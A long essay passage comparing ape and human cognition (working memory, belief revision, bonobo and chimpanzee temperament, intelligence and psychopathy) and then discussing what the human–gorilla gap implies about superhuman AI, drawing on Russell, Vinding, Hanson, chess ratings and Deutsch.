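Ayumu got about 80% of trials right however briefly the numerals appeared. The students got worse as the display time fell, and at 210 milliseconds they were far behind him. Ai also got worse, and her scores were below the students' average. The claim that chimpanzees outdo people therefore depended on a single chimpanzee in this comparison.

Ayumu had also had far more practice. After long training on similar tasks, he completed ten sessions of 50 trials, while each student completed one session. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) let two people practise and found that they matched Ayumu's accuracy. In 2010, the psychologists Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson pointed out the flaw in the comparison in a letter to *Science* and trained two students to outperform Ayumu. Collins (2024) recounts this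 in *Humans 1, Chimps 0* to correct his own 2012 post, which had taken the chimpanzee's victory at face value.

The correction may not apply to longer lists. In *The Chimp Challenge*, Roberts and Quillinan turned the task into an online game, which about 170 people played. With five numerals, 66 of them came within 5% of Ayumu's score at the shortest time. However, the researchers had selected players who were already scoring well, and the game used consecutive numbers, which makes it easier. With nine numerals, the players succeeded on only 75 of 2,347 attempts, and the best player got 18% right. Roberts and Quillinan mention reports of chimpanzees getting 80% right with eight numerals. But half of the players completed no more than 24 trials of any kind, so lack of practice could explain this gap too.

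Ayumu's performance does not show that chimpanzees have more working memory than humans in general. Read and colleagues estimate that a chimpanzee can hold about two items in mind and an adult human about seven. One of their arguments is that a quarter of the chimpanzees at Bossou in Guinea never learn to crack nuts, which requires a stone anvil, a nut and a stone hammer. They suggest that these animals cannot hold a third object in mind, but the failure could have many causes, so it is weak evidence for a memory limit. The Conversation's *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own* describes a test in which chimpanzees had to remember which boxes they had already searched. The best of them remembered at least four, and one young chimpanzee remembered more than seven.

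### The case for a difference in kind

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli could accept nearly all of these results, because *Darwin's mistake* is about a narrower ability, reasoning about relations between relations. "Bigger than" is an ordinary relation between two cups. To see that a kitten is to a cat as a puppy is to a dog, a person has to notice that two relations are the same.

In a typical test of whether an animal can compare relations, it sees two identical shapes, AA, and chooses between BB and CD. BB is correct because its shapes also match each other, even though they look nothing like A. Some chimpanzees pass after learning to use plastic tokens for "same" and "different". Penn and colleagues argue that the animal may just be noticing how much variety each pair contains. Only CD has any, so the animal can match AA with BB without comparing relations.

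Penn and colleagues make a similar point about apes that seem to understand other minds. A chimpanzee that leaves food alone when a stronger rival is watching might know what the rival can see, or it might have learned that approaching food in front of a rival ends badly. They think only humans reinterpret what they perceive in terms of abstract roles. People can see that a cuckoo and a con artist play the same role, though they share no visible feature. If this is right, apes and people often succeed at the same task through different mechanisms, and extra speed or practice would not give an ape the human mechanism.

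Critics object that somebody can always invent another simple rule after the experiment, so experimenters have tried to rule out particular rules in advance. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes a game in which a chimpanzee and a competitor took turns choosing from three buckets. Both saw the experimenter hide one piece of food, but only the chimpanzee saw where another piece went. If the competitor had already chosen, out of view, the chimpanzee avoided the food that both had seen, which had probably gone. In the control condition the chimpanzee chose first, which let the researchers check that chimpanzees weren't just avoiding anything a rival had looked at. The chimpanzee could still have been following a rule that rivals go to places where they have watched food disappear, but that rule is hard to distinguish from a basic idea of what a rival knows.

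Others accept that people reason better about relations but attribute this to how much people can hold in mind. Comparing two relations means keeping track of four things at once, which would be too much for an animal that can hold only two in mind. Read and colleagues make this argument and call the resulting differences qualitative. However, by the definition used so far, a difference that more memory would remove is one of degree. Penn and colleagues need the stronger claim that an ape able to hold seven items in mind would still fail at such comparisons.

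There is also evidence that chimpanzees can do some logical reasoning. In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, Jones and Call (2024) hid food in one of two cups, let a chimpanzee choose, and then offered to swap its choice for a smaller but certain reward. Chimpanzees took the certain reward more often when they hadn't seen which cup the food went into. They also adjusted their decisions accordingly when they learned what was in the cup they hadn't chosen. Jones and Call conclude that an animal without language can reason that if food is in one of two cups and isn't in the first, it must be in the second. This makes the gap look smaller, but the inference doesn't involve a relation between relations.

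### Chimpanzees that revise their beliefs

A more demanding study, *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues, 2025), tested whether chimpanzees respond to evidence about evidence. The researchers worked at Ngamba Island in Uganda, one of the sanctuaries that had supplied chimpanzees for the battery. They ran five experiments with 15 to 23 chimpanzees in each, according to 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds*.

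The researchers began by giving a chimpanzee two clues that pointed to different boxes, and let it choose after each one. It might hear something rattle in one box and then see food through a glass panel in the other. The chimpanzees tended to switch boxes when the better clue came second and to keep their first choice when it came first, so they weren't just following the latest clue. In the next experiment, the researchers replaced the view of the food with a trail of food leading to a box. The rattle was now the better clue, and the chimpanzees treated it that way.

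The data files for *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (2025) describe a rational model in which a chimpanzee adds up the evidence it has received and favours the box with more. For example, if seeing food counts for 3 and hearing a rattle counts for 1, the chimpanzee favours the box with visible food, whichever clue came first. The researchers compared this model with three alternatives, in which the chimpanzee sticks to its first belief, follows the most recent clue, or follows the most noticeable one. The chimpanzees behaved as the rational model predicted.

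Another experiment used three boxes, with a strong clue for one, a weak clue for another and none for the third. After the experimenter took away the box with the strong clue, the chimpanzees mostly chose the one with the weak clue, so they hadn't forgotten that clue. The researchers also tested whether chimpanzees count the same evidence twice. The chimpanzees were more likely to change their choice after another piece of food was dropped into a box, which was new evidence, than after the box was simply shaken again.

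In the last experiment, the researchers gave the chimpanzees information that undermined a clue without supporting the other box, which philosophers call an undermining defeater. In one version, a chimpanzee chose a box because it had seen food through blurry glass, and the experimenter then revealed that the "food" was a picture stuck to a screen. In the version with sound, the experimenter took a stone out of the box that had rattled. For comparison, the experimenter sometimes revealed a clear screen, or took out a leaf, which couldn't have made the noise. In terms of the earlier example, the picture cuts the value of the better clue from 3 to 0, so the chimpanzee should switch to the box with the weaker clue.

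*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), an abstract for a talk at the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP), reports statistics for these designs. With 22 chimpanzees, switching was significantly more common after a defeater than after the clear screen or the leaf (χ² = 16.27, p < 0.001), and whether the clue was visual or a sound made no significant difference. The two experiments with conflicting clues, each with 15 chimpanzees, also gave clear results (χ² = 14.03 and 20.52). Chance is a very unlikely explanation for these effects, but the statistics don't measure how often the chimpanzees changed their minds.

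The 2026 abstract adds an experiment in which a chimpanzee chose a box and a competitor then chose the other one. The chimpanzee could see whether the competitor had looked at any evidence, but not what the evidence was. The 22 chimpanzees gave up their choice more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only the chimpanzee did. The result (p = 0.043) is only just significant at the usual 0.05 level, so the experiment needs repeating.

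Jan Engelmann, who worked on the 2025 study, said in Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* that the behaviour is very hard to explain without some kind of reflection. A sceptic could say that a chimpanzee that sees a stone come out of a rattling box simply stops expecting food there, without thinking about why it had expected any. The researchers tested how chimpanzees react to a picture or stone with no earlier clue, which helps rule out the possibility that they simply dislike boxes containing these objects. The leaf trials also suggest that chimpanzees have some idea of what can make a noise. But none of this requires them to see that two different situations have the same structure, so Penn and colleagues could keep their main claim.

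The study also had no human participants, so it can't show whether people are better at this than chimpanzees. Engelmann's team is now repeating it with monkeys and children. O'Madagain, Helming and colleagues (2022), in *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions*, had already tested apes and children with evidence that contradicted a belief, and found the same basic ability in both. Very young children may find unreliable evidence harder than the chimpanzee results suggest. *Nonverbal Rationality?* tested two-year-olds, dogs and pigs with one informant who reliably showed where a reward was and another who was right only half the time. None of the three groups responded selectively to the unreliable informant. But they had to learn over many trials which informant was unreliable, which is quite different from seeing a stone come out of a box.

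### Language and cumulative culture

Hanna Schleihauf thinks the crucial human trait may be social. People "give and ask for reasons", she told Scientific American. A chimpanzee can notice that a rival has looked into a box, but it can't ask what the rival saw or argue about what it means. People can also use the reasoning of someone who died two thousand years ago.

Learning from others makes cumulative culture possible, in which each generation improves the knowledge and techniques it inherits. Chimpanzees do learn from each other, and some groups crack nuts while others don't, but their techniques stay simple. If each generation invents one new technique and passes on a fixed share, s, of the techniques it knows, the group will end up with about 1/(1 − s) techniques. That is 2 techniques if the share is 50%, 10 if it is 90%, and 100 if it is 99%. If nothing is ever lost, the number grows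 without limit. Two species that differ only modestly in how well they learn from others could therefore end up with very different cultures.

The biggest gap in the battery was in social learning, where children scored 86% and chimpanzees 10%. These figures don't belong in the formula, because the task had only three trials and the demonstrator was always a human. Schmitt and colleagues, who followed the same procedures, gave credit only for copying the demonstrator's method, so an animal that got the food its own way would have failed. Still, the result fits the idea that children are unusually good at learning what other people know.

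Language improves this kind of learning because people can describe things they can't demonstrate, such as a flood that happened before the listener was born. It may also change how an individual thinks. Words and symbols make relations easier to handle, which could be why tokens for "same" and "different" help chimpanzees with the matching test. Ayumu's feat depended on numerals that people invented and taught him. But Penn and colleagues doubt that language is the whole explanation. Some people who lose most of their grammar after a stroke can still do arithmetic and work out what others believe.

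Many differences between apes and people look like differences of degree, because more practice or a different upbringing narrows them. People matched the chimpanzee Ayumu on five numerals after a few practice sessions, and growing up with people may have narrowed the gap in pointing for the apes Chantek and Erika. No one has yet shown a large gap between apes and people in weighing evidence.

The better candidates for a difference in kind are abilities that chimpanzees have not developed with age or training. Read and colleagues report that young chimpanzees learn to sort objects into simple groups and reach the next level of complexity about four years later, but never reach the level after that, which children do reach. They also cite researchers who found little convincing evidence that a chimpanzee and a companion ever attend to something together, each aware that the other is attending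 to it. However, researchers have tested few animals on these abilities, and apes have often later passed tests that people thought were beyond them.

Humans and chimpanzees differ most clearly in cumulative culture. Both lineages have had about six million years since their last common ancestor, and chimpanzees still open nuts with stones. But this gap is between societies, and the calculation about techniques shows that it could have grown out of a difference of degree between individuals. Penn and colleagues think that individual minds differ in kind as well. Their view would be hard to defend if a chimpanzee with no training in symbols could reliably solve new analogies between things that look nothing alike.

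## Whether motives and ability vary separately in apes and people

People and chimpanzees differ so much in both ability and motives that comparing them can't show whether one depends on the other. Chimpanzees and bonobos make a better comparison. Their ancestors separated only one or two million years ago and they are genetically very similar, but researchers describe bonobos as warier of new things and more tolerant of others while eating. If temperament and ability vary separately, the two species could score similarly on tests of ability despite these differences.

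### Two similar species on the same tests

Herrmann, Hare and colleagues (2010), in *Differences in the Cognitive Skills of Bonobos and Chimpanzees*, gave the Primate Cognition Test Battery to 34 bonobos at a sanctuary in the Democratic Republic of Congo. They compared the results with those of the 106 chimpanzees from the 2007 experiment. The illegal bushmeat trade had orphaned all these apes, and people had raised them alongside others of their own species. Upbringing is therefore a less likely explanation for any difference than it was when the chimpanzees' rivals were German toddlers. These are the percentages of correct responses on the battery's six groups of tasks, or scales:

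| Scale | Female chimpanzees | Male chimpanzees | Female bonobos | Male bonobos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 69 | 73 | 71 | 67 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 64 | 66 |
| Tools and causality | 66 | 65 | 57 | 48 |
| Social learning | 16 | 10 | 13 | 5 |
| Communication | 58 | 56 | 59 | 46 |
| Theory of mind | 40 | 41 | 51 | 54 |

Chimpanzees did better than bonobos on tools and causality but worse on theory of mind (the gaze following and intentions tasks). The species did not differ significantly on the other four scales. Both differences remained when the researchers used only the 34 chimpanzees that best matched the bonobos in age and sex. If each scale counts equally, chimpanzees average 52% and bonobos 50%, but neither species did better on every scale.

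Temperament may have influenced which skills each species developed. Herrmann and colleagues had expected bonobos to do well on theory of mind because shy, observant children tend to be good at it. An animal that hangs back and watches others gets more practice at predicting them. Wild chimpanzees use many kinds of tools to get food, while wild bonobos use very few. If this explanation is right, a difference in temperament accompanied different ability profiles, even though the average scores were almost the same. That would be a mild version of Heylighen's view that values and knowledge develop together.

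However, the evidence for the explanation is thin. The researchers didn't measure the temperament of the apes they tested, and the theory of mind scale contains only two tasks. Macaques have outscored chimpanzees on the same scale, so the bonobos may simply have been more inclined to look where someone else was looking.

### When motives decide the score

An ape can also fail a test that it understands. *Tolerance Allows Bonobos to Outperform Chimpanzees on a Cooperative Task* (Hare, Melis and colleagues, 2007) compares the prediction that chimpanzees would cooperate better because they hunt together in the wild with the prediction that bonobos would cooperate better because they are more tolerant.

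The researchers first let pairs of apes eat from a long platform, with the food sometimes in two dishes and sometimes in one. Both bonobos in a pair ate in an average of 4.4 of the six trials, compared with 2.8 for chimpanzees. Next, the researchers put the platform out of reach and threaded a rope through loops on it. If one ape pulled alone, the rope came out, so two apes had to pull together. When both dishes held plenty of food, 4 of 8 bonobo pairs and 11 of 16 chimpanzee pairs succeeded at least once. The difference was not significant.

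A year later, the researchers tested 12 apes of each species again. The two species did equally well when the food was easy to share, but bonobos did better than chimpanzees when there were only four small pieces in a single dish. When a chimpanzee pair succeeded, one of the two took at least 93% of the food, whereas no bonobo took more than 68%.

The chimpanzees understood the task, since five of the six pairs had practised with the rope far more than the bonobos had. But a chimpanzee that expects its partner to take everything has little reason to pull, and if it doesn't pull, the partner gets nothing either. Someone who saw only the one-dish trials might have concluded that bonobos were better at working out how to cooperate.

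Breeding for temperament can change test scores too. Hare and colleagues mention that foxes bred to be less fearful and aggressive were better than ordinary foxes at using human gestures to find food. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* reports a similar pattern among macaques, where the more tolerant species did better on tasks that two animals had to do together.

Nolte, Sterck and van Leeuwen (2023), in *Does tolerance allow bonobos to outperform chimpanzees on a cooperative task?*, repeated the work at Leipzig Zoo, after checking that each ape could operate the platform alone. Bonobos again cooperated more when the food was in one dish. But in the main analysis of 11 bonobo pairs and 89 chimpanzee pairs, neither species was more likely to eat together. In both species, pairs that ate together more often also cooperated more. Tolerance therefore seems to help particular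 pairs cooperate, but it may not explain why bonobos did better than chimpanzees. Only seven bonobos took part in the cooperation test, so one or two unusual animals could have affected the result.

### Whether bonobos are peaceful

If bonobos and chimpanzees have more similar temperaments than researchers once thought, the two species' similar scores are weaker evidence that motives and ability vary separately. In *Differences in expression of male aggression between wild bonobos and chimpanzees*, Mouginot, Wilson and colleagues (2024) followed 12 male bonobos for 2,047 hours and 14 male chimpanzees for 7,309 hours. Aggressive acts involving these males were 2.8 times as frequent among the bonobos, or 3 times as frequent counting only acts with physical contact.

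Chimpanzees and bonobos differed in whom they attacked. Male attacks on females made up about a third of the aggressive acts recorded among chimpanzees, compared with 3% among bonobos. Female bonobos, which often outrank males, attacked males much more than female chimpanzees did. Male chimpanzees also ganged up in 13% of their attacks, compared with 1% for male bonobos.

Mouginot and colleagues suggest that male chimpanzees may fight less often because fighting is more dangerous when an opponent can call on allies. They refer to the Hawk–Dove game, a simple model of animals competing for something worth V, such as food. A "hawk" fights and a "dove" gives way, so a hawk takes everything from a dove, while two doves share. When two hawks fight, each is equally likely to win V or to be injured and lose C. If C is greater than V, the share of hawks settles at V/C. For example, when V is 2, half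 of the animals will be hawks if C is 4, but only a quarter will be if C is 8, even though the food is worth the same to them. The number of fights is therefore a poor measure of how much animals want what they are fighting over.

Brian Hare, who led the 2007 experiments, accepted that the theory of how bonobos became less aggressive needed work, but told The New York Times (2024) that "Chimpanzees murder, and bonobos don't". Researchers have still not confirmed any killing by bonobos. The University of Arizona's *Wild chimpanzees demonstrate rare instance of division and collective violence* (2026) describes a Ugandan chimpanzee group that had split in two by 2018. One side then attacked the other, and at least 24 chimpanzees were killed in the conflict. Bonobos can also be violent. *Coalitionary intra-group aggression by wild female bonobos* (Pashchevskaya, Kjærland and colleagues, 2025)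 reports that several females attacked an adult male while some of his close relatives stood by.

Wild groups of chimpanzees and bonobos live in different places and eat different food, which makes it hard to separate the effects of species from those of surroundings. Bryon, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently*, reduced this problem by studying 101 chimpanzees and 88 bonobos in 22 zoo groups. They found no overall difference in aggression between the species, but large differences between groups of the same species. As in the wild, bonobo females were more aggressive towards males than chimpanzee females were.

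The two species probably differ in motives, but less generally than "peaceful" and "warlike" suggest. The difference seems to depend on whom an ape is dealing with, and perhaps on which group it grew up in.

### Wanting to help and to share attention

People and apes may also differ partly in their motives. The psychologist Michael Tomasello, who worked on the battery experiments, argued that great apes can understand others' intentions but that only humans share intentions, by taking on a goal together and coordinating their parts in it. *(No) Empathy for the Monkey?* (de Saint-Laurent, 2015) summarises his evidence that young children eagerly help an adult who seems to be struggling with a simple task, while apes help only if they get food. Since food is enough to make apes help, Tomasello concluded that they understand what the adult is trying to do and mostly lack the wish to join in.

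On this account, much of human ability came from a wish to share goals and attention. People with this motive teach each other, and their knowledge builds up into cumulative culture. A species without the motive might never have produced a book on engineering. But once the book exists, someone who dislikes other people can learn from it as well as anyone else. A society may therefore need a motive to develop an ability, even if an individual can use that ability without the motive.

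Apes do sometimes help, though. Nolte and colleagues cite experiments in which chimpanzees helped people and other chimpanzees, and in which bonobos helped members of other groups get food. de Saint-Laurent adds that wild chimpanzees warn companions that haven't noticed a danger. Wild apes seem to cooperate out of friendship and kinship, so an ape that ignores a struggling experimenter might have helped a friend or relative.

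Experiments that compare bonobos and chimpanzees directly have had mixed results. Nolte and colleagues count four that found bonobos more cooperative or generous, four that found chimpanzees more so, and three in which neither species helped. Three of the four that favoured chimpanzees tested whole groups instead of pairs, which may partly explain the disagreement. In *Targeted helping and cooperation in zoo-living chimpanzees and bonobos*, only pairs of female bonobos helped or cooperated. The male chimpanzees didn't, even though they got on well and males often support each other in the wild. A failure to help in one experiment is therefore weak evidence that an animal never wants to help.

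Tomasello may also have attributed too much to motives. De Saint-Laurent points out that sharing attention requires an animal to control what it attends to, and that experimenters often need a long time to get an ape to do a task. People might differ from apes mainly in general abilities such as forming concepts, which would make us "just very clever apes". An ape that helps for food might also be following a learned routine without understanding the adult's goal as a child does.

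### Intelligence and callousness in people

Data on whether ability and motives vary separately are much better for people than for apes. Psychologists have measured both intelligence and psychopathic traits, such as callousness, lack of remorse, manipulation and impulsiveness, in tens of thousands of people. Because brilliant psychopaths are common in fiction, people may expect the two to go together.

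Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues (2019), in *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems*, combined 105 correlations between intelligence and psychopathy and found an average of −0.07. An abstract of an earlier version gives the sample as 27,094 people. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* reports a similar average, −0.075, from 34,253 people. It also found correlations of 0.02 between intelligence and both Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate people coldly (1,901 people), and narcissism (2,634 people), neither significantly different from zero. An earlier analysis of 48 samples by O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection*, found no consistent link between intelligence and any of the three traits. These analyses share many of the same studies, so they don't independently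 confirm each other.

A correlation of −0.07 between intelligence and psychopathy makes one almost useless for predicting the other in an individual. Differences in intelligence account for about half of one percent of the variation in psychopathy scores (the square of −0.07 is 0.0049). If both measures follow a bell curve, about 48% of people with above-average intelligence have above-average psychopathy scores, compared with 52% of people with below-average intelligence. Someone who used an IQ test to guess which of two strangers was less psychopathic would be right about 52 times in 100.

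The average might hide stronger links with particular traits. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found that intelligence had a correlation of 0.14 with the interpersonal traits, such as superficial charm and manipulation, and −0.16 with the emotional traits, such as callousness. But results varied widely between studies, and *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* found no link with the interpersonal traits.

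In both analyses, people who scored high on the impulsive and antisocial side of psychopathy tended to do slightly worse on intelligence tests. This could be true even if intelligence doesn't make people care more about others. Some psychopathy tests count a criminal record toward the score, and a clever person might avoid crime because they have a good job to lose. An impulsive person might also rush through an intelligence test and, like the chimpanzees with one dish, do worse than they could.

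*General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* suggests a stronger link. It pooled the original scores from seven studies, covering 966 people, and found a correlation of −0.32 between IQ and psychopathy, which would raise the 52 correct guesses in 100 to about 60. Most of the seven studies had individually found correlations of around −0.1. Each may have included too narrow a range of people to reveal the full link. Alternatively, pooling may have created most of the link, since a group of prisoners can differ from a group of patients in both average IQ and average psychopathy for reasons that have nothing to do with how the two are related within either group.

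There is less evidence about kindness. The closest trait in this research is honesty-humility, which covers sincerity, fairness and a lack of greed. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* cites work that found it unrelated to cognitive ability. But researchers measure this trait with questionnaires, and people who describe themselves as fair don't always share. The figures give little support to Aaronson's view that intelligence and good goals are connected, although his main argument was about education.

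### A narrow range of minds

Apes and people belong to one small branch of the evolutionary tree, and their motives overlap a great deal. Even very callous people usually want food, comfort and status. The studies of psychopathy measure how much people care about others, so they can't show whether a mind could care only about paperclips.

The range of intelligence among people may also be too narrow to reveal a strong link. Suppose intelligence and callousness had a correlation of −0.5 across a huge variety of possible minds, and people varied in intelligence only a tenth as much as those minds. If the same straight-line relationship held throughout, the correlation among people would be about −0.06, which is close to the real figure.

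The weak link among people could equally result from human biology. A childhood brain injury, for example, might make someone both more impulsive and worse at intelligence tests. That cause doesn't apply to machines, but engineers might link a machine's motives to its abilities in another way, such as by training both with the same rewards.

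## What the gap between humans and apes implies about minds above ours

Gorillas are much stronger than people, but whether they survive depends mostly on what people do with their forests. The AI researcher Stuart Russell used this comparison in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* quotes him as saying that we control other species because of our intelligence, so the thought of something smarter than us makes us queasy. People might lose control of their future to more capable machines, as gorillas lost control of theirs to people, and Russell calls this the gorilla problem.

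Writers use the comparison to support two claims. The first is that a much more capable machine could decide what happens to us. The second is that we could no more follow what such a machine was doing than a chimpanzee can follow an election. Either claim could be true without the other. Prisoners may understand their guards and still be unable to leave, while someone who can't follow a conversation between two mathematicians is in no danger from them.

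### Control over gorillas

An unarmed person would lose a fight with a gorilla, and toddlers did about as well as chimpanzees on the physical tasks in the test battery. But gorillas are in danger from farms, mines, roads and guns, which took many people and many generations to develop. The comparison therefore gives us little reason to fear a single machine slightly cleverer than a person, but more reason to worry about machines that could accumulate knowledge and equipment as a society does.

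People have also used their power over gorillas to protect them, which is largely why mountain gorillas have become more numerous since the 1980s. What a powerful machine did to us would likewise depend on what it wanted. In The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun objects that being intelligent doesn't make something want to dominate. That is true, but most of the people who cut down gorillas' forests do it for timber and farmland, not because they want to dominate gorillas.

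Greater intelligence doesn't always bring control. In a 1998 exchange about his essay on superhuman intelligence, Vinge agreed with the physicist Michael Nielsen that people don't dominate bacteria. Some bacteria can double in number in 20 minutes, and bacteria live in places people can't reach. We also need them to digest our food. People are more like gorillas than bacteria, because we breed slowly and need a lot of land. But machines might depend on us for electricity and repairs, as we depend on the bacteria in our gut.

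Gorillas also had no say in how humans turned out. Russell jokes that their ancestors accidentally created the human lineage. Unlike those ancestors, people can test machines first and decide not to go ahead with them. This is a good reason to hope that we will do better than gorillas, but only if people use these options before the machines are powerful.

### Steps from zero to one

Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that comparing the gap between humans and chimpanzees to a gap between humans and a superior mind is misleading, because the most important differences between people and chimpanzees can arise only once. One is symbolic language, which lets people build up theories. Chimpanzees have no physics, while people can predict where the planets will be many years from now. A more intelligent species could make those predictions slightly more accurate, but it couldn't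 repeat the step from having no physics to having some, or discover evolution by natural selection a second time.

The second difference is cumulative technology. Other animals get their energy by eating, whereas people also harvest hundreds of quintillions of joules a year from their surroundings. A machine could harvest more, but Vinding regards this as a difference in quantity, and people already increase the amount every year without such a machine.

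He adds that both steps were mostly cultural. Early humans probably had about the same potential to learn physics as we do, but nobody could teach it to them. If human power came from what many brains built together over thousands of years, a better brain in one machine wouldn't suddenly make it far more powerful than everyone else.

Vinge suggested that superhuman minds would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. The economist Robin Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they "seem incapable of any abstract comprehension". He argued that people can think abstractly, so they could learn the general nature of a mind much more capable than their own. In the email discussion *Incomprehensible Minds*, Hanson (1998) complained that comparing us to ants ignores everything we have learned about minds from computer science, neuroscience and other fields.

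Vinding also quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who imagines someone turning a solar system into a computer. We can already work out some of its limits. For example, light takes years to travel between neighbouring stars, so two such computers would need years to exchange a message.

Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, though he still suspected that superhuman minds would be unknowable. He had also come to find it plausible that a superhuman mind might make conscious decisions much as a person does but have extraordinarily good intuition, because it combined vast amounts of information outside its awareness. We could understand such a mind in outline without being able to explain its hunches, and perhaps it couldn't explain them either.

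Vinding is right that nobody can repeat the steps he describes, but there might be other steps. A chimpanzee that tried to list everything it was missing would not think of algebra, so our failure to think of another step is weak evidence that none remains. One candidate is the ability to copy skills directly, which people could never gain through practice. Every new surgeon has to spend years learning what older surgeons already know, while copying a file can give one program everything another has learned.

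A machine wouldn't need a mind different in kind from ours to have power over us. At the Battle of Omdurman in 1898, a British-led army with machine guns and modern artillery killed more than 10,000 Sudanese soldiers and lost about 50. Both sides had language and technology built up over generations, and their minds didn't differ in kind. The British-led army won because it had much better weapons.

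### What chess ratings show

Vinding also criticises the idea that intelligence runs along a scale on which the least intelligent people and Einstein are close together and future machines are far above them all. He uses chess to show how wide the human range can be. Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings, D. If a draw counts as half a point, the weaker player's expected score per game is

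1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

A beginner at chess might have a rating of about 300, and Magnus Carlsen reached a record 2882. Vinding cites estimates that the best possible player would be rated about 3600, which would put Carlsen far closer to perfection than to a beginner. Vinding adds that computers could beat novices in the 1950s but didn't beat Kasparov until 1997, when they had about a million times more computing power.

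Chess programs have since passed the supposed limit. The Computer Chess Index (2026) rates Stockfish 18, released in January, at 3665 when it has plenty of time to calculate, and rates a version from October 2021 at 3606. Carlsen's rating has fallen to 2804, his lowest since 2010, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). If these ratings were on the same scale, the gap would be 861 points and Carlsen's expected score would be about 0.7%. He would still be nearly three times as far from a beginner as from Stockfish, so Vinding's main comparison would hold.

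The numbers are not really on the same scale, though. Stockfish got its rating by playing other programs, and the chess programmer Larry Kaufman wrote in *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems*, a forum discussion, that such tests exaggerate the differences people would see. Another discussion, *CCRL scaling versus human player*, suggests that the method used by one group of testers, the CCRL, instead compresses the differences between ratings. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, posted lists for that group that rate Stockfish 18 at 3829 in one variant of chess and 4093 in another. It makes little sense to treat any one of these figures as an absolute measure of skill.

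Elo ratings may also understate improvement near the top, because two almost perfect players will draw nearly every game. Stockfish gained 209 points between its February 2018 and October 2021 versions, but only 59 over the next four years. It may be running out of better moves to find, or its improvements may no longer show up in the ratings.

Handicap games make the gap look bigger. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that versions of its program can start without a rook and still beat grandmasters by wide margins in rapid games. When the program starts without its queen, a person needs to be nearly an International Master, the title below grandmaster, to break even in very fast games. If both sides played perfectly, the side missing a rook would lose, so the program must be winning because people make mistakes. The limit on how well anyone can play therefore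 doesn't determine how easily a machine can beat us.

A modest gap on Vinding's scale also lets the stronger player control the result almost completely. A player rated 700 points below an opponent can expect to score about 1.7%, or fewer than two points from a hundred games. Carlsen knows all the rules Stockfish follows, and its programmers can explain how it searches for moves, but any of them would still lose a match against it.

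### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch goes further than Hanson and argues that people could understand anything that any other mind could. The argument he gave in podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch* has one part about hardware and one about software.

The hardware part of Deutsch's argument relies on Alan Turing's idea of a simple imaginary machine that can carry out any computation if it has enough time and memory. Deutsch says the brain can also run any program, so only speed and memory limit what it can compute. If somebody builds a machine that thinks faster than we do, we could use the same technology to speed up our own thinking.

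The software part concerns explanations. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that aliens might understand things we never could, just as apes can't understand quantum mechanics. Deutsch replies that if this required a special part of the brain, that part would be just a kind of computer exchanging signals with the rest of the brain, so an artificial device could send the same signals, and anyone could have one fitted. He calls people universal explainers, and in *The Beginning of Infinity* he compares the belief that only superhumans could understand some things to belief in the supernatural.

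If Deutsch is right, no mind differs from ours in kind, because enough extra speed and memory would remove any difference. But a person can compute something without understanding it. Someone who worked through Stockfish's program with a pencil would eventually make the same moves as Stockfish without knowing why any of them was good. The philosopher John Searle used a similar example, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook.

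Deutsch can reply that the second part of his argument addresses this, but that part shows at most that we could add any missing hardware. If someone needed a new brain part to understand an alien theory, that would support Rees's view of people as they are now.

Deutsch thinks an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone made intricate enough changes to its neurons. If so, apes have roughly the right hardware, and it must be their software that keeps them from understanding quantum mechanics. Deutsch believes human software has no such limits, but universal hardware can't be the reason, since apes have that too.

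The philosopher Colin McGinn defended a view closer to Rees's in 1989. He called a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts could never let it understand that theory. Rats' minds are closed to ideas that monkeys can grasp, and monkeys' minds to ideas that we can grasp. McGinn argued that our minds are closed to the explanation of how brains produce consciousness. We observe brains through our senses and consciousness through introspection, and neither shows us what connects the two.

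McGinn thought the connection between brain and consciousness was natural, so Deutsch's comparison with the supernatural is unfair to him. The tides obey the laws of physics even though no rat will ever understand them. But McGinn's example doesn't prove that cognitive closure exists in people. In 1600 nobody could explain why children resemble their parents, because nobody had discovered genetics.

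Patel objects that people differ in what they can learn. He says more than a fifth of Americans in a national survey couldn't do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence, and asks whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch answers that, apart from people with brain defects, the difference is in software. He compares it to not speaking Mandarin. Most people who don't speak it could learn, but they don't want to enough. He adds that someone forced to move abroad often learns a language they never wanted to speak.

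Patel then points out that identical twins raised apart have similar IQs, with a correlation of about 0.8, which he thinks suggests a difference in hardware. Deutsch suggests that parents might unconsciously respond to some unknown trait that twins share. That's possible, but it assumes a lot about a trait nobody has identified. Still, the correlation doesn't show that anyone has an absolute limit. Someone who learns physics at a tenth of the usual speed might still be a universal explainer, even though they wouldn't live long enough to finish the course.

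### LeCun, Hassabis and the no-free-lunch theorem

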